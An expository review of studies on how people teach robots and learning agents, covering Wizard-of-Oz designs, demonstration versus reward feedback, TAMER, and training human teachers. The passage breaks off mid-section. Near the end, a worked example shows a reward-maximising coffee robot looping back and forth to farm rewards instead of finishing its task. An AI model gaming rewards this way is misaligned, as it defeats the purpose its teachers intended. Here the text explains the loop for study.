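Teachers added reward to what they were already doing and kept using demonstration steadily, with about a third of its uses in each phase.

BLUI's teachers also used reward far less than Sophie's players did, perhaps partly because Sophie's players had no other official way to teach, whereas BLUI's teachers could show the student what they wanted. The tasks also gave teachers different numbers of actions to reward, since a plane takes over a minute to reach a boat, while a cook picks up an egg every few seconds.

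### Forty-four more teachers

The group then repeated the drone task with 44 non-expert University of Arizona students, who each taught for at least 20 minutes. Teachers now also had an explicit way to test their pupil, and a chat window for anything the other tools could not express. They rarely used the chat to teach. Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues (2011) take this as good news in their workshop slides, *Humans Teaching Robots*, because existing algorithms can learn from demonstrations, examples and feedback, and people could apparently say most of what they wanted with those.

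The trouble lay in how people used the tools. Kaochar and colleagues sort the teachers into three groups by how well organised their lessons were:

| Style | Share of teachers | How they taught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structured | 16% (7 people) | Named objects only with the labelling tool, marked procedures clearly, and tested only what they had taught |
| Semi-structured | 50% (22 people) | Tested what they had taught, but named some objects explicitly and others only implicitly |
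| Free-style | 34% (15 people) | Tested things before teaching them, mixed explicit and implicit names, and left the boundaries of procedures unclear |

Only one teacher in six used the interface roughly as a programmer would hope. Kaochar, Peralta and colleagues (2011) also conclude in *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* that teaching styles varied considerably, and they group the styles by types of interaction, patterns of testing and organisation of lessons.

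Unclear boundaries would seriously mislead a learner that copies demonstrations. For example, a teacher might mark the start of a procedure called "fly to cargo boat", send the plane to a boat, mark the end, and only then turn on the radiation sensor and take a reading. A program that learns only the marked steps will fly to the next cargo boat and do nothing there. Some teachers went through the steps without marking a procedure, so the program would also have to work out that it had been given a lesson. Even a well-marked demonstration can contain steps that don't belong to the task. In one printed example, the teacher pauses the plane before using the sensor and unpauses it afterwards. The pausing may have been part of the task, or the teacher may just have wanted more time.

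A human wizard can easily fill such gaps, which may be one reason the teachers left so many. Kaochar and colleagues write that when the student "acted smart", most teachers were "pretty sloppy and unorganized". A limited student pushed people towards programming in Perry's study, whereas a very capable one seems to let them leave out much that a program would need. A real learner will probably be more capable than the first and less capable than the second, and its teachers may behave differently from either group.

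The sloppiness had some regularity. Teachers chose meaningful names, so a program can guess that "fly to cargo boat" is a procedure and "cargo boat" an object, even when a teacher has entered the object's name with the procedure tool. The group built a first program to interpret lessons automatically, and *Challenges to decoding the intention behind natural instruction* (2011) uses that program's difficulties to illustrate how hard the task is. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) summarise the Arizona group's advice to designers that an interface should let people teach with one signal, refine the result with others, and test the learner from time to time.

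### Why reward came late

Kaochar and colleagues infer from the late rewards that reward is most useful, at least in this task, for fine-tuning behaviour that other signals have started. This is plausible, because a student that already does roughly the right thing can learn from a happy face whether it has got the details right, but it could not learn from one what a cargo boat is or that a plane should take a radiation reading.

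However, the study measured when people gave rewards, not what the rewards achieved. Another explanation for the timing is that teachers had little to judge early in the session. They began by naming boats and commanding the plane themselves, and few people would send a happy face to a plane for following a direct command. The student had to show what it had learned only when the teacher asked it to carry out a procedure by itself, which teachers were unlikely to do before they had taught it one.

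The follow-up gives this explanation some support. Over the 44 sessions, testing became more important as time went on, and Kaochar and colleagues describe a very common cycle in which people taught something, tested it and then gave feedback. If feedback mostly follows tests and tests mostly come late, feedback will come late too, even if teachers are just as willing to give it at the start. Suppose the 12 teachers in the main study had run 6, 24 and 50 tests in the three phases. Then 3, 12 and 25 rewards would be one for every two tests in each phase. These test counts are invented to illustrate why a proper comparison needs the number of rewards per attempt by the student in each phase.

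One of the printed cycles also looks more like confirmation than fine-tuning. The teacher demonstrates "fly to cargo boat", asks the student to perform it near a different location, tells it that it has achieved the goal, and sends one happy face. The student has already achieved the goal, so there is nothing to adjust. Separate counts of happy and frowning faces would help distinguish confirmation from fine-tuning, because teachers who are fine-tuning should have some errors to point out, but the main study does not report them.

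Praise came early in the pilots, where the student acted on request almost from the start. By a rough count, the three Wubble World transcripts with unscrambled text contain 23 messages of praise, with nine in the first third of the sessions, eight in the middle third and six in the last. One teacher typed "good" right after first suggesting that the student pick up a brick. Sophie also acted from the start, and her players rewarded her from the first quarter of training onwards.

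This evidence has weaknesses. Typing "good" in a conversation is partly politeness, which people may not extend to a panel of faces. There were only three sessions, and more than half of the praise came from one of them. The BLUI teachers may also have needed time to get used to an interface with several tools, and turned to the faces only once they had mastered the others. Even so, the idea that teachers gave little early reward because there was little behaviour to judge explains more of the observations than the idea that they saved reward for fine-tuning, because it also accounts for the early praise in Wubble World and Sophie's Kitchen.

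The two explanations are compatible, since nobody can fine-tune behaviour that does not exist yet, but they lead to different designs. If people save reward for the finishing touches, a learner can rely on demonstrations first and reward later. If they reward whenever they see an attempt, a learner can get feedback early by attempting the task early, even if it does it badly. Demonstrations do not always come first. In *Uncovering Patterns in Humans that Teach Robots through Demonstrations and Feedback*, 58 people teaching a simulated robot arm tended to give feedback earlier than demonstrations.

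## Wizard-of-Oz designs that limit what the wizard knows

In a Wizard-of-Oz study of teaching, the wizard can do the right thing without having learned it from the teacher. The wizard may already know the task, and in any case understands people as another person would. Suppose a hidden researcher plays a robot that carries coffee across a room. The owner says "careful", and the robot walks around the rug, but only because the researcher already knows about the rug. The owner then has no reason to demonstrate the detour or criticise the route, and someone reading the log could wrongly conclude that one vague word was enough to teach the robot. People may have to teach an actual machine quite differently.

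Few early studies guarded against this. In *Wizard of Oz Studies in HRI* (2012), Riek reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction (HRI). Researchers limited what the wizard could make the robot do in 90.7 percent of them, but limited what the wizard could recognise in only 11 percent. Even if a robot has only ten stock phrases, a wizard who hears every word and sees the whole room can still pick the best one.

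### Two participants and a restricted view

Sheline and MacLellan (2018), in *Investigating Machine-Learning Interaction with Wizard-of-Oz Experiments*, propose a dual-sided, restricted-perception experiment, which limits both what the wizard knows about the task and what the wizard perceives. The wizard is a second participant who does not know the task and has to learn it from the teacher. The designers decide what inputs their future system would receive, such as typed sentences and a list of detected objects, and what outputs it could produce, such as a few movement commands. They then give the wizard an interface with the same inputs and outputs. Sheline and MacLellan built web-based software for such experiments and tried the design on service-robot tasks as a proof of concept.

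Designers learn more from such an experiment when the wizard fails than when the wizard succeeds. If an attentive adult can't learn the task from the available signals, a program with the same inputs will probably struggle too. But a program without the adult's common sense may fail even if the adult succeeds.

The design is most useful for testing an interface before anyone has built the learner behind it. *A Human-Centered Approach to Designing Teachable Systems* (MacLellan, Harpstead and Sheline, 2019) separates the interactive part of a teachable system from the part that learns, and in this design the second participant stands in for the part that learns. *Designing Teachable Systems for Intelligent Tutor Authoring* (Gupta and MacLellan, 2021) proposes using the design for tutoring software, which typically takes developers 200 to 300 hours to write for each hour of instruction. The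 design's elements predate its name, since the first Arizona pilot had already used students new to the task and, in some sessions, scrambled text.

Restricting the learner's view can also change how people teach, because teachers may refer to things the learner can't see. *Show or Tell?* (2020) used a game in which participants taught other participants, and varied how much of the learner's view the teacher could see. Demonstration was more robust to these changes than explanation. A restricted-perception study may therefore favour demonstration if its teachers don't know what the learner can see.

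### Teaching with only "yes" and "no"

In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) studied how people teach with *prosody* (features of speech such as pitch, rhythm and loudness) so that they could write an algorithm that learns from it. People adapt to the learner, and teachers were less expressive in early pilots where the robot followed a fixed path. A two-participant design avoided this problem by using a human learner who could hear the teacher's voice.

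Twenty-eight people took part in 14 pairs, each made up of a teacher and a wizard. The teacher saw a grid with a robot, a nut, a squirrel and three bombs. The robot had to collect the nut and take it to the squirrel without hitting a bomb. The wizard saw only the robot on a bare grid, heard the teacher live and moved the robot with the arrow keys. The robot took one step every 1.25 seconds. If the wizard pressed nothing for a whole step, the robot began to move at random, as a learning algorithm does when it explores. Each pair played a practice round and then three recorded rounds on a new map.

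Teachers could say only "yes" and "no". The researchers told them that a computer was listening to their words and tone, that it could not see the objects, and that they should speak as if to a two-year-old. Wizards knew that they were hearing another player, but not what the robot had to do. In the practice round, they could see the important squares in grey, without the objects on them, so they knew that a few places mattered.

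Across all pairs, teachers said "yes" significantly more often than "no", which is consistent with the surplus of praise in Sophie's Kitchen. Loudness differed significantly between the two words for 13 of the 14 teachers, and "no" was generally louder. Pitch differed significantly for seven. The instruction to be expressive probably increased these differences, so the study can't show how much prosody people would use unprompted.

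Knierim and colleagues also tested whether prosody reflects how good a move is. They measured a move by its *advantage*,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from making move a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards, and V(s) is the return from playing perfectly all along. The best move has an advantage of zero, and every worse move has a negative one. Loudness correlated significantly with advantage for only three teachers. The correlations were weak, one of them was negative, and there was no significant relationship across the whole group (p = 0.23).

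Even the positive correlations are poor evidence about tone of voice. Before the analysis, the researchers multiplied the loudness of every "no" by −1, so a teacher who said "yes" to good moves and "no" to bad ones at a constant volume would also produce a positive correlation. This makes the weak results more puzzling, since they suggest that even the words many teachers chose did not closely match the quality of the move. Perhaps the analysis paired some words with the wrong move, or teachers were judging the robot's general direction.

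The recordings may still be useful to a learner. Knierim and colleagues trained TAMER, which learns from human feedback, on the four sessions with no missing data. For three of the four teachers, it learned significantly more of the best moves when it received prosody as well as words, but the average improvement over all four was not significant.

In a smaller study without a wizard, one person gave demonstrations and feedback together by playing three Atari games for ten minutes each while saying "yes" and "no". The player used these words to react to events and to anticipate them, much as Sophie's players used rewards. Feedback like this can show a learner which parts of a demonstration not to copy, such as losing a life. Knierim and colleagues added the words and their pitch to T-REX, an algorithm that infers a reward function from ranked demonstrations. The agents' average scores rose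 from 414 to 663 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 679 to 704 in Seaquest and from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders. These scores come from the best of three training runs for each game.

### What the wizard's keystrokes could show

The wizards' key presses record how people interpret feedback. Suppose the robot steps east and the wizard hears "no". A wizard who thinks the word was about that step will probably turn back, while one who thinks it was about the area may avoid the east side of the map for the rest of the game. After the last round, the wizards also drew what they thought was the best path and marked squares as good, bad or neutral, which could help tell these interpretations apart.

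Knierim and colleagues kept the keystrokes for research on "local and global interpretations" of feedback, but their published results concern only the teachers. They have not yet reported how the wizards interpreted what they heard.

Any such analysis would have to exclude the random moves, which don't reflect what the wizard believed. It would also describe a learner who already knows what "no" means. A wizard who hears a string of increasingly excited yeses may guess that the robot is getting close to something, as in the children's game of hot and cold. A program would need to have that idea built in or learn it from data.

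### Wizards who follow a script

Researchers can also play the learner themselves and limit their own responses with written rules. Allison, Luger and Hofmann did this with 18 players aged 11 to 15 in *Spontaneous Interactions with a Virtually Embodied Intelligent Assistant in Minecraft* (2017). The players had to build mazes in Minecraft, a game about digging up blocks and building with them, alongside a character named help_bot, supposedly an AI that learned by watching people. A researcher in another room controlled help_bot, following a script for working out what the player was doing and joining in. In one task help_bot responded only to actions in the game, and in another it also responded to typed messages.

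Allison and colleagues found nine main ways in which players tried to interact with help_bot:

| Channel | Approach | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Game controls | Demonstrating | Laying the foundations of a wall |
| Game controls | Prompting | Throwing help_bot an axe so that it would cut wood |
| Game controls | Correcting | Refilling the bottom of a pit it had dug too deep |
| Game controls | Pointing | Standing on the spot they meant |
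| Text | Instructing | "follow me" |
| Text | Labelling | Building a hut and typing "this is a shelter" |
| Text | Questioning | "can you fight?" |
| Text | Encouraging | "well done" |
| Text | Cancelling | "stop" |

Players used the game controls most often to demonstrate, and next most often to correct. Instructions were by far the most common kind of text. Players seldom gave explicit negative feedback, although two hit help_bot to tell it that it was doing the wrong thing. Some said afterwards that they had meant their encouragement as feedback to help it learn.

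The researchers had told players that help_bot "learns from what it sees you do", and its script made it imitate them, so the popularity of demonstration is less striking. The players' corrections are more informative. When a player refills a pit that help_bot has dug, the action is also a judgement on help_bot's work. A learner that treated it as an ordinary demonstration would start filling in pits. The script avoided this mistake with a rule that help_bot should take note when a player reversed its work.

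Ramaraj and colleagues wrote a similar protocol for their block-wall study. Ten people taught a simulated robot to build walls of coloured blocks, and all knew that a researcher was playing the robot. The robot learned a concept from a single example. If an instruction contained one unknown word, the robot named it, as in "I don't know right of", and if there were several, it replied only "I don't understand".

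Ramaraj and colleagues sorted what the teachers said by intention. Teachers *informed* the robot of something new, *expanded* on what it knew with further examples, *evaluated* what it had learned, *corrected* gaps or errors in its knowledge, and *revised* their own instructions. Their lessons ranged from 46 to 223 turns. The classification has no separate category for praise. When one teacher said "Good job" after the robot had finished a wall, the researchers took this to mean that the robot was right to believe it had succeeded. On that reading, a teacher can use praise to end a test without asking the robot to change its behaviour.

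A script makes the learner more consistent, but it covers only what its designers foresaw. When one teacher asked the robot why it could not build a wall, the researcher had no scripted answer and could only repeat "I cannot do that". The wizard also still has to decide what a sentence means before applying the rules, which is often the hardest part for a program.

### When the wizard's record becomes a demonstration

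A wizard's log pairs situations with the actions the wizard chose, so it has the same form as a demonstration. In *Learning from the Wizard*, Knox, Spaulding and Breazeal (2016) used such logs to train a robot that plays with children aged four to eight. The child and robot shared a tablet app about mixing colours. A hidden operator first controlled the robot in sessions with 29 children, choosing among 30 actions such as making an emotional sound, asking for a colour or doing nothing.

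Every 100 milliseconds, the software described the situation with 122 numbers, including the colour on the screen and the time since the child's last action. It labelled each description with whatever the operator had done in the previous 100 milliseconds. From these examples, it learned to estimate how likely the operator was to take each action in a given situation. The autonomous robot then chose its actions at random according to those probabilities. For example, if celebrating had a constant probability of 3 percent per time step, the robot would wait 3.3 seconds on average before celebrating.

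In an experiment with 85 other children, Knox and colleagues then compared the operated robot, the autonomous robot and the tablet alone. Those who played with a robot smiled more and volunteered to play for longer than those with only the tablet. None of the 11 measures of behaviour differed significantly between the two robots. With an average of 28 children per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

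This method works best if the wizard perceives only what the robot can. Sequeira, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues limited their wizard in this way in *Discovering Social Interaction Strategies for Robots from Restricted-Perception Wizard-of-Oz Studies*, in which a robot tutored pairs of school students in a game about building a sustainable city. The wizard saw the output of the robot's own software, such as facial expressions and detected keywords. If the wizard had heard the whole conversation and responded to a joke, the log would have contained the response but not the joke, and no algorithm could have learned the connection.

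The data were still messy because the wizard had responded differently to identical readings, and in about 90 percent of the examples the right answer was to do nothing, so a robot that never acted would have scored about 90 percent. Sequeira and colleagues therefore added hand-written rules and used a cautious learning method. In a comparison with 78 students, ratings of how lively the robot seemed averaged 3.78 out of 5 with the restricted wizard, 3.76 with an unrestricted one and 3.35 with the autonomous controller. Restricting the wizard's view seems to have had little effect on these ratings, while replacing the wizard with a program seems to have lowered them.

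Both robots learned how to behave towards a child or student, not how to learn from a teacher. Teaching a robot to learn from a teacher would require recordings in which the wizard is the learner. The prosody study produced such recordings, with each "yes" or "no" followed by the wizard's next key press. A program trained on them might learn to interpret feedback as people do, and might also pick up human misunderstandings, like that of the Wubble World student who mistook a line of sight for a path.

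### Deception and delay

All these designs except the block-wall study depend on people believing that no person controls the machine. In interviews for *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications* (2024), seven researchers named hiding the wizard as a challenge. None of the Minecraft players voiced suspicion before the researchers told them the truth, although some may have had doubts they didn't mention. Knox and colleagues asked directly, and 47.2 percent of the children with the human-operated robot thought a person was controlling it, compared with 52.8 percent of those with the autonomous one. These were young children, but the result is a good reason to ask teachers what they believed rather than assume the deception worked. In a two-participant design, the wizard also knows about the deception, so Knierim and colleagues had to ask their wizards not to discuss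 the procedure with people who might take part later.

The block-wall study avoids deception, but it can't show whether people would explain as much, or say "Good job" as readily, to a real robot. Allison and colleagues planned to test this directly by comparing players who believed they were dealing with an AI to those who believed it was a person.

Human reaction times cause a different problem. TAMER handles the delay by spreading each piece of feedback over several recent moves, according to how long people usually take to respond. If the robot's latest move began 0.4 seconds before the teacher said "no", the curve that Knierim and colleagues used gives about a 42 percent chance that the teacher meant that move and about a 56 percent chance that the teacher meant the one before.

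The wizard adds a second delay that this calculation does not include. The "no" has to cross the network, and the wizard has to hear it and press a key. By then the robot may have taken another step towards the bomb. To the teacher, the robot seems to have ignored the criticism, and the natural response is to repeat it more loudly. Some of the extra loudness of "no" may therefore be a reaction to a slow learner, and teachers might be less loud with a program that responded at once. Researchers could test this by varying only the delay. A 2026 study discussed later avoids the wizard's delay by having no live interaction, but its teachers can't adapt to a learner as they go.

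## Demonstration and feedback compared with the same teachers

In a 2011 pilot study, 16 students taught two simple control tasks by demonstration and by feedback. They taught working learning programs instead of a hidden person, so the study could measure what each method achieved. Knox, Taylor and Stone report in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* that demonstration produced better policies on both tasks, but feedback did about as well when students gave it second. The study was too small and unbalanced to show why.

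### Two tasks and two learners

In Cart Pole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced upright. An attempt ends when the pole tips too far or after 300 time steps. In Mountain Car, a car has to reach the top of the hill on its right as fast as possible, but its engine is too weak to drive it straight up. It first has to reverse up the hill on its left to gain momentum. It can accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and it has at most 500 time steps.

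The students were taking a first course in computer science. They all taught Cart Pole before Mountain Car, and for each task a simulated coin toss decided which teaching method came first. They practised each method before the recorded session. Three students did not finish Mountain Car, which left 13 for that task.

Students demonstrated by steering with two or three keys. When giving feedback, they watched the agent act and pressed one key to reward it and another to punish it. Faster pressing counted as stronger feedback. The handout warned them not to reward actions they expected but had not yet seen, which Sophie's players had often done.

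Both learners used *k-nearest neighbours*, a method that looks up the recorded situations most similar to the current one. Suppose the pole leans right and the demonstration learner looks up three similar situations. If the student pushed right in two of them and left in one, the learner pushes right.

The feedback learner was a version of TAMER, which Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. TAMER treats each reward as a sample of a function H(s, a), the reward the person would give for action a in state s. It learns an estimate of that function, written Ĥ, and chooses the action with the highest estimate:

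$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \hat{H}(s,a').$$

If pushing right earned +1, +1 and 0 in the three most similar cases, and pushing left earned +1, −1 and −1, a simple average gives estimates of 0.67 and −0.33, so TAMER also pushes right.

Unlike Sophie's Q-learning update, this rule has no term for future reward. Knox and Stone argue that it does not need one, because a person who praises an action has already considered where it leads. In Mountain Car, a Q-learner has to discover by trial and error that backing away from the goal helps it get there later. TAMER can learn this at once from a person who praises the car for backing up. But a person who does not realize this and punishes every move away from the goal will teach the car to push uselessly against the right-hand hill.

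In TAMER's first tests, nine people trained agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average, while Knox and Stone's own reinforcement learner cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. The best programs of the time, however, eventually cleared hundreds of thousands. *Deep TAMER* (2017) added a neural network and reused each piece of feedback many times, so agents could learn tasks with much larger state descriptions.

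### Seven predictions

Knox and colleagues listed three advantages that they expected demonstration to have and four that they expected feedback to have.

| Method | Expected advantage | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Better learning, because the teacher supplies the action | Better policies on both tasks |
| Demonstration | Good performance from the first attempts, because the teacher is in control | Better performance during teaching, but no way to separate an early advantage from a general one |
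| Demonstration | Controls familiar from video games | Not measured |
| Feedback | The same two buttons for every task, even one too complex to perform by hand | Not tested |
| Feedback | Less skill at the task needed | Tentative evidence of the opposite |
| Feedback | Less mental effort | Not measured |
| Feedback | The teacher can see what the agent has learned | Clear benefit in Mountain Car only |

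The choice of tasks favoured demonstration, because anyone who has played a video game can steer a cart with two keys.

### Feedback worked better second

Students got better results from feedback when they had already demonstrated the task. In the second sessions alone, demonstration and feedback scored almost the same.

However, the coin toss put feedback first for 14 of the 16 students in Cart Pole and nine of the 13 in Mountain Car. A fair coin would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 2 about once in 240 sets of 16 tosses. Since feedback worked worst when it came first, the overall averages probably understate how well it can work.

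The imbalance also makes the Cart Pole result hard to interpret. Only two students demonstrated before giving feedback, and they did better than the other 14 with both methods. They may have been good at the task, in which case the order made no difference.

Mountain Car gives better evidence. The four students who demonstrated first got better results from feedback than the other nine did, but slightly worse results from demonstration, so they were not simply better teachers overall. Everyone had already used both sets of controls on Cart Pole, which suggests that the four learned about the task, not just the controls. Someone who has driven the car knows that it must back up first and will not punish it for doing so. Still, four people is a very small group, and Knox and colleagues ran no significance tests because the whole sample was small.

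After 11 students had finished, the researchers also began telling the others to give feedback often. Feedback then produced better results on both tasks, but so did demonstration, which this advice should hardly have affected. The later students may just have been more able. More feedback also does not reliably improve teaching. In a Tetris experiment that Knox, Glass and colleagues describe in *How humans teach agents*, people gave more feedback when the agent chose worse moves in response to a drop in feedback, but the effect on the agent's learning was unclear.

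A comparison with the 2009 study also suggests that preparation matters. Trainers in that study had more preparation for Mountain Car and heard high scores announced to motivate them. During teaching, their agents performed much closer to the level of the 2011 demonstrators, though still below it. The two studies differed in other ways, so preparation may not explain the whole improvement.

### Demonstrators cannot see what the agent has learned

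After each teaching attempt, Knox and colleagues ran the learned policy 1,000 times without the teacher and compared its score with the score during teaching. In Mountain Car, policies learned from demonstration did much worse than the students had, while policies learned from feedback did about as well as they had during teaching. In Cart Pole, policies learned from demonstration did worse than the students, and policies learned from feedback did better than they had during teaching, by a similar amount.

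Matching the performance seen during teaching is easier for an agent taught by feedback, because that agent starts out knowing nothing, whereas a demonstrator is usually competent from the start. Policies learned from feedback still scored lower overall than those learned from demonstration. More importantly, a person giving feedback watches the current policy and can respond to its mistakes, whereas a demonstrator sees only their own performance and may stop teaching without knowing that the learned policy fails.

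People teach better when they can see how the learner behaves in situations they have not demonstrated. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) reports this result from two experiments. A replay of what people had just demonstrated helped them catch slips, such as demonstrating the wrong target, but they still left gaps in their set of demonstrations.

### Different scores for the same mistake

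Knox and colleagues tentatively concluded that people need more preparation to teach by feedback than by demonstration. The feedback buttons are simple but unfamiliar, and people who know little about a task probably find a good strategy faster by controlling the agent than by judging it. The researchers recommended that teachers first perform the task or watch someone do it well.

Newer work suggests that knowing the task may not be enough. In a 2025 Yale study by Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, 36 people scored a robot as it played the card game Set. Each card has four features (number, shape, colour and filling), and three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The robot had to find the only set among 12 cards. Participants first learned the rules, tried each board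 themselves and saw the solution. They then scored each of the robot's attempts from 1 to 10. The robot made the same preset choices for everyone.

A wrong choice can be partly right because it includes one or two of the three correct cards, or because it follows the rules on up to three of the four features. If the robot picks two correct cards and a third that breaks the rules on three features, a person who counts correct cards will score the choice as nearly right, but one who counts features will score it as mostly wrong.

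Georgiou and colleagues fitted a formula to each person's scores:

$$\text{score} = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{correct cards} + b_2 \times \text{features that follow the rules}.$$

On average, the formula explained 84 percent of the variation in a person's scores. Only the number of features had a statistically significant effect for seven people, only the number of correct cards for nine, and both for 20. People agreed about success, scoring it 9.87 on average, so they differed in how they gave partial credit, not in what they wanted the robot to do.

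To test whether the differences mattered, the researchers used each person's formula to score choices on 10 million simulated boards of eight cards and trained a neural network on those scores. On 1,000 new boards, the networks found the set 62.9 percent of the time on average, with a range of 3.2 to 100 percent. The worst network did little better than guessing, which would succeed on 1.8 percent of boards (one in 56), so a person can score choices consistently with the right goal in mind and still teach a learner almost nothing.

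Familiarity with machine learning, AI or Set made no significant difference to how well the networks learned. Similarly, in the 2009 TAMER study, the four Mountain Car trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the 15 with one. But the Yale study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It compared 12 people who knew machine learning fairly well with 24 who did not. Its test statistic implies that the same group's network was more accurate in about 65 percent of all possible pairings between the groups (p = 0.13).

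The robot did not learn during the sessions, so participants could not notice that their scores were unhelpful and change them. The networks also learned from formulas rather than the scores themselves, which may have exaggerated the differences between teachers.

### Learning to give the right score

With guided practice, people can learn to give the scores that a particular learner needs. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) asked 20 novices to score a robot arm's movements towards a target point. Each novice used a slider to score eight combinations of position and movement. Everyone then practised, but only half saw a second bar showing the ideal score. In this guided group, scoring errors fell by 83 percent and the robot's path errors by 89 percent. The others did not improve significantly. On a second skill that nobody had practised, moving to a line, the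 guided group's scoring errors fell by 64 percent. The robot's path errors fell by 70 percent, but this could have been chance (p = 0.27).

The guided group had to learn scores that many people would find odd. In one training example, the arm starts far from the target and reaches it in a single large movement, yet the ideal score is −100, the lowest possible. The formula subtracts points for distance from the target and for the size of the movement. Each accounts for half of the penalty here, so staying still would score −50.

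These scores suit a learner that adds up rewards over time. If later scores count in full, staying still for one step and then moving in the best possible way loses about 131 points in total, compared with 100 for going straight to the target, so the learner can learn that staying still is worse. TAMER could not learn this from the same scores, because it treats each reward as a judgment of the action and its consequences. It would need people to score the large movement above staying still, which they would probably do without training. The amount of training people need before giving feedback therefore depends partly on how the learner interprets that feedback.

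Sun and colleagues also trained ten other novices to demonstrate the movements. Robots that learned from these demonstrations followed a more accurate path than robots that learned from scores for the first 2.8 seconds when reaching for the point and the first 0.7 seconds when moving to the line, but a less accurate one after that. The two groups had different teachers and learning algorithms, so the comparison does not show which signal is better in itself.

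### Demonstrators need preparation too

Demonstration seemed easy in the 2011 pilot, but the students had only a few keys to press. A person using a robot arm can complete the task every time and still teach the robot badly. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) first showed this in simulation. They generated sets of 30 successful demonstrations and trained a neural network on each set. Policies trained on demonstrations with a consistent path, grip and timing succeeded at 87.5 percent of grasps and 62.5 percent of peg insertions. Success fell to 12.5 percent or less when any one of the three varied.

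They then randomly assigned 20 novices to a trained group and a control group of ten each. Participants moved real objects by hand while a headset showed a virtual robot gripper at their fingertips. The trained group practised picking up a prism with three visual aids: a tube that marked the path, a display that showed where to grip, and a speed bar. The control group gave the same 90 practice demonstrations without the aids.

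For each test, participants gave 30 new demonstrations per task, or per route in the obstacle task, without aids. The researchers checked that every demonstration worked when the robot replayed it. They then trained a separate policy for each person and measured how often it succeeded on the robot.

| Test | Trained group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
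| Prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects into a bowl, in order | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping around an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later | 84.6% | 45.6% |

All the differences after practice were statistically significant and very large. Practice alone had almost no effect on the control group. This is unsurprising, since they saw only that each of their demonstrations succeeded, and their demonstrations already succeeded before practice.

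After two months, the trained group led by 24 and 39 percentage points, compared with 55 to 66 earlier. But the later tests used different tasks, so the smaller lead does not measure how much of the skill people forgot. In *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills* (2021), by contrast, demonstrators who had practised with a score for guidance were not significantly better than a control group without it. Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024) had more success with simple motor skills in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, where training improved the accuracy of the robot's learned skill by 79 percent, and by 64 percent on skills outside the training.

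The 2026 training mainly taught people to be consistent, which helped one type of neural network learn from 30 examples. Experts chose the path, grip and speed in advance. A different learner might benefit more from varied demonstrations, and people trained for one robot might have to change their habits for another. The study included no feedback, so we can't tell from it whether better demonstrators also give better feedback, or whether feedback could have fixed the control group's policies.

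### Asking for a demonstration first

It is reasonable for a robot to ask for demonstrations before feedback. Demonstrating may teach people what good performance looks like, and it gives the robot some behaviour worth judging. If the robot then performs what it has copied, the teacher can see mistakes that would otherwise stay hidden. This order would also suit teachers like those in the Arizona study. According to *How humans teach agents*, 58 percent of those who used rewards gave them only after testing the student.

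The 2011 pilot did not test demonstration and feedback on the same agent, because each agent started untrained. A student who had already demonstrated Mountain Car then gave feedback to an agent that had not learned from those demonstrations, so any benefit of demonstrating first came from what the student had learned. In practice, the robot would keep what it learned from the demonstrations. This could make feedback more useful than in the pilot, or less useful if people see that the robot is competent and stop paying attention.

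A robot can also prepare its teacher by saying what to look for. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot works out from demonstrations which aspects of the task the person neglected, such as how close the arm comes to someone while carrying coffee. For each preference comparison, it then shows two movements that differ in one of these aspects and asks the person to focus on it. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the robot's estimate of what people wanted. Because the method needs demonstrations first, it cannot show whether giving them made people better judges.

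It is also unclear whether people need to demonstrate at all, because more time with the task in any form might have helped just as much in the pilot. Researchers could test this by having four groups give feedback: one after demonstrating the task, one after watching an expert, one after an equally long practice session with feedback, and one with no preparation. If watching an expert worked as well as demonstrating, people could use it to prepare to judge robots too complex for them to control.

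## Experiments on rewards and demonstrations as communication

A robot can treat praise as a reward to collect, as Sophie's Q-learner did, or as a judgment of what it has just done, as TAMER does. Which approach works depends on what people mean by praise. Mark Ho, then a psychologist at Brown University, studied this with colleagues in a series of experiments, and later asked a similar question about demonstrations.

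### Incentives and messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two accounts of how people teach with rewards. In the first, a reward is an incentive: the teacher expects the learner to want rewards and arranges them so that doing the task properly earns the most. In the second, a reward is a message that the last action was right, and the teacher expects the learner to work out the task from these messages.

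The two accounts predict the same rewards if the task is to press a lever once, but their predictions can differ when the learner can go back and earn a reward again.

Suppose the coffee robot is one step from the table. Its owner gives +1 for every step towards the table and −0.5 for every step away. A robot that reads these as messages steps forward and finishes. Now suppose the robot wants as much reward as possible and has a discount factor of 0.95. Finishing earns 1. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

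$$\frac{-0.5 + 0.95 \times 1}{1 - 0.95^2} \approx 4.6,$$

so the coffee never arrives. Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*.

The owner could break the loop by punishing backward steps more heavily (by more than about 0.85) or by giving less than about 0.63 for forward steps that stop short of the table. The loop also beats finishing only if the robot gives enough weight to future reward. With Sophie's discount factor of 0.75, the loop would be worth 0.57, less than finishing. TAMER would finish too, because it ignores future reward.

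### Teaching a dog to walk home

Ho and colleagues built a task in which rewards that work well as messages are poor incentives. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. It should follow a path up two squares and then right two squares to a house in the top right corner. The other four squares are a garden, which it should avoid.

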